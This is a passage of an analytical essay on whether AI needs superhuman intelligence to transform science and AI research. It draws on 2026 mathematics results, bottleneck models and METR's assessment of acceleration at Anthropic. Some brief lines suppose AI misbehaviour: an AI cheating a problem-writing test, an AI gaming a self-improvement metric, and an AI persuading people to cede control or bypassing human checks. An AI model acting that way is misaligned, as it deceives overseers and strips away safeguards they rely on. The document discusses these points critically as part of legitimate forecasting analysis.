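The calculation overstates these rarities, because most children never train for the Olympiad.

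The Olympiad also has a maximum score, 42, which several AI systems reached in July 2026, including ones from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu. That score gives each of them a "maths IQ" of at least 177. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same result, so the scale can't measure the difference between the two achievements, which is the difference that matters for science.

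A harder test wouldn't help for long, because an IQ is a rank among people. Even the best of everyone who has ever lived would score only about 200, so an AI that no mathematician in history could match would score "over 200", whether it was slightly or vastly better. We also couldn't infer the AI's other abilities from its score.

Under another proposal, an AI would pass if it could write problems that human experts couldn't solve with their usual tools but whose answers they could easily check. The AI could cheat, however, simply by multiplying two enormous primes and asking for the factors. A better rule would require another AI to solve the problem without seeing the answer. Such contests could rank AI systems once humans could no longer compete, much as chess programs now get their ratings from games against other programs.

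### Uneven ability

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Superintelligence is already here, today* that AI became superintelligent without thinking better than people. Computers already had superhuman memory and speed. Language models added roughly human-level reasoning, and the combination can read a whole scientific literature in minutes and work on a proof without rest. He compares this to humans, who dominate other animals even though chimpanzees have better working memory and rabbits distinguish sounds better. He thinks AI may never have much better judgement and taste than the most thoughtful people, because people may already be close to the limit.

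When Smith wrote, AI's record in mathematics fitted this description well, and its advantage was one of breadth and numbers. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,100 conjectures, and AI had helped move about 100 of them onto the solved list within a few months, mostly by finding answers that already existed in the literature. Smith quotes Tao as saying that AI was sweeping through the long list and picking off the easiest problems, which people would never do systematically.

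The autumn's results went well beyond filling gaps in the literature. They included a proof that no algorithm can beat a certain speed. Smith's description of AI's reasoning as that of "a fairly smart human" therefore no longer holds in mathematics, where he had said he would be surprised if AI didn't surpass people. His point about judgement could still be right, since none of these results tested it. People had chosen nearly all of the famous problems long before.

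Smith's standard for superintelligence is much weaker than Bostrom's, and an AI could meet it without being more intelligent than humans. His essay therefore supports the view that fast, well-informed AI with human-level intelligence would be enough to transform science.

### Whether mathematics has been transformed

The rate of discovery in mathematics has risen a lot. Aaronson mentions a new proof in quantum complexity theory that would have been one of the field's top results of 2025, but in November 2026 he had to remind himself that it had happened. Its author had used AI, which by then no longer surprised anyone.

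It is less certain that the rise will last, since three months is a short time. One encouraging sign is that AI's results are already building on each other. Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends less than six weeks later, on 16 November. In human mathematics, a new theorem often takes years to find its first major use.

Aaronson thinks people may need years to understand these solutions. After two weeks of very hard work, Harvey understood a small fraction of the multiplication paper, while Claude seemed to understand all of it within minutes. Aaronson also quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. She says OpenAI's proof of the conjecture relies on a bizarre new kind of code and is so badly written that she needed AI to read it.

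The Riemann proof is harder still. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a guide to the proof, which he wrote with the help of three companies' AI tools. Two days after the announcement, the guide had reached 265 pages and still relied on 13 statements that it didn't prove.

How much this matters depends on what the mathematics is for. AI can evidently use results that no person has understood, and an engineer can use a theorem without following the proof. Where people have to understand each result before anyone can build on it, their reading speed will limit progress however intelligent AI becomes. The delay in human understanding matters most where people value understanding for its own sake or need it to decide which questions are worth asking. AI might also become much better at explaining. Harvey suspects the problem is partly that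 OpenAI's papers suit AI readers better than human ones.

AI has transformed how well-posed problems are solved, but it has not sped up human understanding nearly as much. The effect outside mathematics is small so far. A blow-up result for an idealised fluid has no immediate practical use, and most of the new algorithms are too slow for problems of realistic size.

### A laboratory, and the price of checking

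Laboratory results are more modest. Smith describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5 worked with an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo. The model proposed mixtures for producing a protein, robots tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. The cost of making the protein fell by 40%.

A commentator whom Smith quotes estimates that a human researcher might test 20 to 30 mixtures in a good month, whereas this system tested 6,000 in each round. At that rate, a single round would take a person 17 to 25 years. The extra testing brought a useful but ordinary saving. Most of the increase in testing came from the robots, and a simpler search program using the same robots might have found part of the saving. The project therefore shows that AI can run a cycle of experiments, but it provides little evidence that AI has an edge in biology.

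The contrast with mathematics is probably due in large part to how easily answers can be checked. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 independent attempts and over 99% with 500. But someone has to pick the correct attempt out of hundreds of wrong ones. A computer can easily do this for proofs written in Lean, so running more copies of a model leads directly to more theorems, whereas each new drug needs its own trial. Automatic checking also helps in training, because developers can reward a model for correct proofs without asking a person to read them.

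Formal verification even lets people accept results they don't understand. Volunteers checked the code within a day of Alpöge's announcement, faster than any laboratory could repeat a major experiment. They confirmed that it ran without errors, that it proved the right statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the evidence.

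Checking in Lean has its own limits. It doesn't show whether a theorem was worth proving, and the checking programs can have bugs. Joachim Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* how AI exposed a series of these bugs during 2026. Developers responded by writing more checkers, including one by Breitner that comes with a proof of its own correctness. A valid Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. According to Torres, three researchers found that OpenAI's written proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match its Lean proof. The theorem still holds, but people who study the paper may be learning a different argument from the one Lean checked.

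Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. This is plausible for small pieces of software, which a computer can test in seconds. It is less obvious for new ways of training large models, where a single test can take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

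## Many fast copies at human level, and what would hold them back

An AI that thinks no better than a good human researcher might still transform science if there were enough copies of it. For example, thousands of agents worked at once on the Navier–Stokes problem. But mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or for engineers to finish a particle accelerator, so results in mathematics can't show how much thousands of copies would achieve in other fields.

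### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that having many AI systems would greatly speed up technological progress. They think AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems can together do as much research thinking as all human researchers. They measure this "AI research effort" by how many human researchers, working remotely, it would take to make the same contribution.

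Their case starts from two trends. In less than three years, the price of running a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens, which they treat as roughly a tenfold drop each year. The computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the number of AI copies at a fixed level of ability could grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows about 4% a year. A population of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers would then outnumber the world's ten million human researchers within about 17 months. In a slower scenario, where training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, AI research effort grows fivefold a year and the same hundredfold growth takes just under three years.

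To work out how much effort a century in a decade would require, they use a standard economic formula:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ / A^β

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. A λ below 1 means researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. A positive β means new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. With these values, technology improves by 1.25% a year when research effort grows by 4% a year.

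For technology to improve ten times as fast, effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. Ideas then also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by about 29 over a decade. The total increase is about 620-fold, compared with ten-million-fold in the slower scenario.

All these copies need hardware. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion. American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has already reached about 2.5% of GDP, according to Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold a year. For total computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 1.85-fold, and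 at that rate it would exceed the whole of US GDP in about six years. So the hardware trend can't last a decade unless chips get cheaper much faster or economic growth speeds up sharply. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that trend, because even in the slower scenario, better algorithms alone bring a gain of 2.5-fold a year, or almost 10,000-fold in a decade.

A more serious difficulty is that many ordinary thinkers can't always replace one better thinker. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against "the world". Four strong players suggested moves, tens of thousands of people voted on them, and Kasparov won. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the game as a reason to expect even more from smarter models than from extra copies, but it is equally a reason to doubt that extra copies could do everything a smarter model could.

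### What adding researchers has achieved so far

Past growth in the number of human researchers gives some idea of what adding more can achieve. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the world's effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology kept improving at roughly the same rate. Each researcher therefore contributed about a twentieth as much to the growth rate in 2020 as in 1930.

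Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in particular industries. Their best-known example is Moore's law, where research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so output per researcher fell by almost 7% a year, or by half about every ten years. Chip designers also had far better tools by 2014. Vinding points out in *When Machines Improve Machines* that Intel's engineers design new chips using computers built on the company's existing ones. This loop brought continued growth, but not explosive growth.

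The results depend on how one measures output, though. Bloom and colleagues count a steady percentage improvement as steady output. But doubling the number of transistors on a modern chip adds billions, whereas doubling it in 1971 added a few thousand. If output is measured by the number of transistors added, output per researcher rose enormously. Percentages are probably better for forecasting economic growth, but they are less clearly the right measure of what researchers discover.

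The figures may also overstate duplication. Ekerdt and Wu (2024, cited by MacAskill and Moorhouse) argue that the ablest people go into research first, so the average ability of researchers falls as the profession grows. They argue that this decline explains about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers. Copies of an AI would all be equally able, so adding more would not lower the average. With no duplication (λ = 1), a century of progress in a decade would require about a 290-fold increase in effort, instead of a 620-fold increase.

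On the other hand, copies of one AI might have the same ideas and so duplicate each other's work more than people do. With λ at 0.5, the requirement would be about 2,900-fold, which is still tiny next to ten-million-fold. Diminishing returns of this kind therefore don't seem enough to defeat the argument. A stronger objection is that research needs things other than thinking, and these might not grow with the number of copies.

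### How much waiting slows research down

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, of which a human team spends 90 thinking and 10 waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking ten times as fast, the project would take 9 + 10 = 19 weeks, so it would go 5.3 times as fast. More generally, if a share s of the work speeds up k times and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

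Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

| Share of the work that speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

With thinking 100 times as fast, the 100-week project takes 10.9 weeks. Making the thinking another ten times as fast would save less than a week, so an advantage that only leads to the same experiments sooner has almost no value at that point. But an AI with better judgement might need only half as many experiments, and the project would then take 5.9 weeks. The same judgement would have saved the human team only 5 weeks out of 100, so skill in choosing experiments becomes much more valuable once thinking is fast.

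Good judgement can save only so many experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 explanations is true and that all are equally likely. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. If each experiment can rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. This cuts the number of experiments by a factor of about 50, but no thinker, however intelligent, could reliably find the answer with fewer than ten yes-or-no experiments without other evidence. A better theorist might find that evidence in old data, however, and start with ten plausible explanations instead of 1,000.

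The formula also describes only a single project. A field can run many projects side by side if it has enough laboratories, and then waiting delays each result without reducing the number of results per year. Waiting is a much bigger problem when each experiment depends on the one before. Ten one-year experiments that have to happen in order take ten years, however many copies of an AI are working on them.

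### Research as a collection of tasks

The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a more detailed model. A research budget pays for many tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and whoever runs the research can move money between tasks. The parameter θ (theta) sets how much the weakest tasks hold back total output. With θ = 1, total output is an ordinary average, so one task done very well can make up for several done poorly. With θ = −1, it is a harmonic mean, which the weakest tasks dominate. If two tasks both start at 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

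Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with a median of about −1. Those estimates came from differences between people on research teams, so they may not apply to machines. But Jones points out that computers already do some research tasks almost infinitely better than people. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't sped up by anything like that factor.

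About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. In the model, if machines became infinitely good at all this non-labour work, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. Removing a third of the delay would make research 1.5 times as fast, and the money saved would pay for 1.5 times as much of the remaining work. If AI could do only half of the non-labour work, because the rest needs telescopes, chemicals and buildings, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

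AI has a much larger effect when it also takes over the work that people do:

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up | Speed-up if money can't buy more of the remaining work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 225 | 15 |

The middle column comes from Jones's formula with θ = −1. The last column is the square root of the middle one, which is what the plain bottleneck formula gives. The difference matters because a laboratory can use its savings to hire more technicians, but not to make mice age faster. For a field whose remaining work is mostly waiting, 15 is therefore a better guide than 225. Both figures assume that machines are infinitely good at everything they do.

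Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. In the model, that is impossible until AI has taken over about half of the tasks humans now do. At 60%, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive, but at 80% only about ten times. So an AI that can do more kinds of research work needs a much smaller advantage at each. This favours the view that human-level AI would be enough, provided it is human-level at nearly everything. However, productivity in the model combines quality, speed and cost, so the model doesn't show how much of the gain would have to come from better work rather than faster or cheaper work.

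MacAskill and Moorhouse also account for physical work and equipment, which they conclude might raise the required increase in thinking to 10,000-fold. But their way of combining thinking and equipment corresponds to θ = 0, where enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. If θ were −1 and equipment stayed fixed with a 30% weight, no amount of thinking could make research more than about 3.3 times as fast. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far thinking can replace experiments, which neither side has measured for AI.

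They also give three replies that don't depend on θ. Laboratories that could turn equipment into discoveries so quickly would have a strong reason to buy more, so the amount of equipment wouldn't stay fixed. AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing one experiment and analysing the results. And overall progress could be rapid even if particle physics made no progress, as long as mathematics, computing and fields that rely on simulation advanced enough. In a footnote, though, they consider a formula in which progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. Under that formula, ten million times the effort makes research about 13 times as fast, and they accept that their case "no longer seems clear" once ideas also get harder to find.

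### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The AI is also smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, although people often cite it as an example of what numbers and speed could do.

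Even so, Amodei doesn't expect it to transform everything at once. He proposes thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, and lists five things that limit them. Cells, animals and hardware only work so fast. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many theories but too few results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so tiny measurement errors grow until prediction becomes impossible. Laws, habits and governments restrict what people can do. And physical laws set limits that no intelligence can overcome, such as the speed of light.

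Amodei guesses that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the progress in biology, and he thinks better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system that the gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few people also tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters.

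CRISPR suggests that biologists overlook valuable ideas, but it doesn't show whether finding them takes better biologists or just more of them. The overall gain also depends on how the other half of progress relates to major discoveries. If the two halves contributed separately, speeding up the discoveries tenfold would make biology 5.5 times as fast. If every advance instead needed equal time for a discovery and for follow-up work that couldn't be sped up, biology would be only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei gets a tenfold overall gain by assuming that most of the other half follows from the major discoveries.

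He is very sceptical that AI could bring 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to happen in sequence and researchers can't get everything right the first time. He also expects AI that improves AI to matter less than many people think, since other limits would soon hold back what the smarter AI could do.

### From discoveries to the economy

*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but predicts slower progress, arguing that human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints are bigger obstacles than he thinks.

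Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to be a "normal technology", go further by distinguishing intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They think people owe their power mostly to technology. Our brains are much the same as they were 10,000 years ago, but we can now fly across oceans and have wiped out smallpox. On this view, a more intelligent AI wouldn't automatically be more powerful, because people could decide which tools and permissions to give it, and could use AI to increase their own power. The distinction is useful, but an AI that was much better at inventing technology, or at persuading people to hand over control, could turn intelligence into power fairly directly.

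They also doubt that AI could do much better than people at some important tasks. In a passage that Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, they argue that trained people already predict events such as elections almost as well as possible. If an event has a 70% chance of happening given everything anyone could know, even a perfect forecaster who bets on it has a 30% chance of being wrong.

Adoption also takes time. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan writes in a 2026 note that AI now produces nearly all of the code at many software companies. These companies release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan expects something similar in other jobs, where AI will do whatever people can specify as a task and people will still have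 to do the essential but hard-to-describe work in between.

The economic data so far fit this picture. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that most American firms use AI little or not at all, and that its effects on jobs and productivity have been small. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026, before the famous results in mathematics.

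Furman estimates that the boom in data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small mainly because about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which don't add to American output. These figures come from a single model and measure only the effects of extra spending. The value of AI's thinking should appear instead in productivity, where Furman sees some signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large".

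Low figures today don't rule out a later surge, and people disagree about how large one could be. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, report that Amodei has said AI could push economic growth to 10–15% a year. They accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4–5% is more reasonable. Even 4–5% would be a great change for a rich country. An economy growing at 4.5% a year doubles in about 16 years, compared with about six years at 12.5%.

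One reason to expect the lower figure is what Jones calls a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back each field of research and slow sectors then hold back the economy. Suppose half of all spending goes on things that AI makes 100 times cheaper to produce, and half on things it doesn't affect, such as land and live performances. If people want the two in fixed proportions, total output less than doubles. This weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that rapid progress in some fields could make up for slow progress in others. They admit that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy because it has become so productive. Farming once employed a large part of the American workforce and now accounts for less than 1% of GDP. But GDP can understate the importance of such a change, since few people would call the revolution in farming unimportant.

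Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if it never becomes much more intelligent than people. His example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. No one at Zeiss could write down how the company does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. AI that watched every step of a factory's work through sensors might discover such tricks quickly, by handling huge amounts of data rather than by reasoning better than people. This is still a conjecture, and the factory would have to test each trick.

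In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) questions whether debates about AI safety should centre on one. He describes two camps. Sceptics such as the writer Ramez Naam expect each gain in AI to require exponentially more money and computing power. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the algorithms behind AI to improve radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers, partly because it already works about ten times as fast as people. His argument requires AI only to match those researchers, not surpass them. But if Smith is right about factories, AI could change the economy profoundly whichever camp is right.

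### Ways round the bottlenecks

In the bottleneck formula, the slow part of the work is fixed, but a better thinker may find a way to avoid it. Amodei expects other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but he expects AI to increasingly find ways around them. For instance, AI might develop a test on cells that replaces a test on animals, or design an instrument to collect missing data.

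The length of a clinical trial, for example, depends partly on how good the drug is. The average new cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need a large trial to detect the benefit. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect size, so a drug that worked three times as well would need about a ninth as many. An AI that designed better drugs would therefore shorten trials without any change in the rules. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious, as when they approved the Covid vaccines in nine months. Trials of drugs against ageing would be harder to speed up, unless someone found an early sign in the body that reliably predicted how long people would live.

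Both sides cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to work out the structures it predicted in one. Jones replies that this enormous gain at one task has not made drug development as a whole much faster. Both can be right, since AlphaFold removed one bottleneck and left the others in place. Unlike AlphaFold, which can only predict structures, a general AI could work on the remaining bottlenecks one after another.

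This reply gives some support to the need for an edge, because better ideas matter most in finding ways around bottlenecks. But it doesn't show that the edge has to be above the human level. People invented the microscope and the computer simulation, and fast copies of good human researchers could presumably invent their equivalents sooner. An edge would be essential only for solutions that no person would find in a realistic time, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

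Institutional obstacles differ from the others because people can choose to remove them. American regulators delayed an important meeting on the first Covid vaccine for almost a month, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such rules won't hold back industry for long, because a few countries could drop theirs, grow much faster and put pressure on the rest. Narayanan would prefer to keep some of the delay, because people can check what AI systems are doing as long as development requires human involvement at enough points. An AI that bypassed those checks would remove a safeguard as well as a bottleneck.

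## How much AI has sped up AI research

AI companies already use AI systems to do much of their research, even though these systems are less capable than the companies' best people. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. If systems like this have made AI research much faster, an intelligence explosion may not require AI that is smarter than the best humans. If research has barely sped up, the reason could be that these systems don't think well enough.

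### An outside assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR also saw test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, but according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

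METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with the earlier pace |
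|---|---|
| Forecast for 2026 by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt | 1.15–1.3 times |
| Anthropic's public statement in August | less than 2 times |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's | at least 1.5 times |
| METR, from the index | 1.9 times |
| METR, from the index with all companies' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

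The first and third rows come from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz argues that the newer unreleased models make it hard to believe that progress jumped only once, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

Anthropic's August statement was also more cautious than its private view. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

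METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before, AI would account for 80 of the extra 100 percentage points, and without AI, Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but it thinks factors other than AI probably helped start it in late 2025.

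Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic also removed the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The public therefore has fairly good evidence that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but much weaker evidence that AI was the cause.

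### How much faster the researchers must be

To double the pace of progress, AI has to do much more than double the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps:

1. A model's ability depends on how much computing power its developers train it with and how good their algorithms are. If only the algorithms start to improve faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
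2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement further, to perhaps 10 times.

Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same gain through hiring, no matter how many people it hired. In this report's terms, she is comparing it to a gain in speed, and the comparison doesn't require AI to have any edge.

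Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12 times, which seems to agree, but staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and pointed out that people find it difficult to estimate such gains accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would be as useful as every employee doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and considers even that very unlikely for Mythos Preview.

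The amount of code written gives another rough check on the speedup. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, calculates that the increase still makes researchers more than twice as productive if each line of code is as useful as before. For example, if coding and other work matter equally and only the coding increases, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

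A further question is how much of the acceleration came from experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more computing power for testing their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different thing. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

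If labour and computing power rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this by METR's 80% gives AI a direct share of 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. Some of the extra computing power would still be an indirect effect of AI, because Anthropic would have had less use for it if its researchers had been slower.

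In these models, experiments are a serious but not absolute bottleneck. In Cotra's first two steps, if computing power and algorithms previously contributed equally to progress, 9 times the labour makes progress twice as fast, and 100 times the labour makes it 5.5 times as fast. An AI that chose experiments better could do more with the same computing power, so improving its research taste might help more than making it faster still.

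### Google DeepMind's account

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim recursive self-improvement could run without people.

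His remark doesn't show that Google's models are improving faster than before, because AI can be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. Suppose that keeping up the old pace takes twice as much research each year as the year before, and that a company's staff grows by half each year. AI would have to make each researcher a third more productive every year just to keep progress from slowing, and the company's managers would rightly say that they depended on AI. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster.

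AI may also have sped up some companies more than others. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites an Anthropic report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. An increase this recent suggests that adopting AI a few months earlier could make a big difference.

### The judgement that is missing

Anthropic's research still depends on people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although the company's researchers saw "signs of life". Claude writes much of the code, but engineers direct and review its work, and Anthropic says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. If METR is also right about the acceleration, AI has sped up research considerably while people supplied much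 of the judgement, so it doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to speed up research a lot. But it may need to be at least as capable as good human researchers before it can take over their work.

The gap may close quickly. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, a company can usually tell within days whether a coding task has succeeded, but may take much longer to recognize a poor choice of research direction.

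### The case that rising costs will prevent an explosion

The writer Ramez Naam takes the sceptical side in a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* According to Noah Smith, Naam argues that each gain in AI requires exponentially more money and computing power. If so, AI's help with research may only offset these growing requirements, and progress could stay steady even when AI does most of the research.

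Tadepalli's argument about research compute fits this view well. AI labour has also become expensive. Patel reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, a researcher would use $1.75 million over 250 working days. No company could keep increasing that spending sevenfold every few months, though the price of a given amount of AI work is falling.

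The jump with Mythos Preview may also have had an ordinary cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it came partly from the model being larger, so later models might fall back towards the old trend. Anthropic might also tune its models more closely to its own tests, which would inflate their scores. METR's later data count against the model-size explanation, since progress stayed fast after the jump and training compute had not grown unusually quickly. The data don't rule out tuning, because METR relied on Anthropic's version of the index.

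If Naam is right, Anthropic's pace should fall back when its spending on experiments and AI labour stops growing so quickly, even if its AI researchers keep improving. Refuting him would take several years of accelerating progress on a nearly constant budget, not just one year of faster progress during a spending boom.

### The case that AI research will go the way of mathematics

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away or more. He now expects it by 2030, largely because of AI's success with well-posed problems in mathematics. Mathematicians want new theories and deeper understanding as well as solutions, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI has shown little ability to ask powerful questions. Patel replies that AI companies have much less need for such questions and theories, because they mainly care whether a new method produces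 a better model. An AI that keeps trying combinations of known ideas could therefore be extremely useful to them.

Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Its main component, attention, was already known. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If many combinations of known ideas remain undiscovered, large numbers of AI systems doing research could find them even if they were no smarter than people.

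Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, addresses Cindy Wu's argument that the hard part of recursive self-improvement is defining a measure of progress that an AI can't satisfy by cheating. Patel proposes measuring how well a model predicts text it has never seen, because this is easy to measure and developers already try to improve it. For broader ability, he suggests testing how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

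Another objection is that progress depends on data from experts in other fields. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples, work that AI might also do.

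Patel accepts that current AI is worse than people at almost everything. He argues that an AI could be good only at AI research and still produce successors with much broader abilities, because good learning methods tend to be general. For example, researchers built the transformer for translation, but it also works for images.

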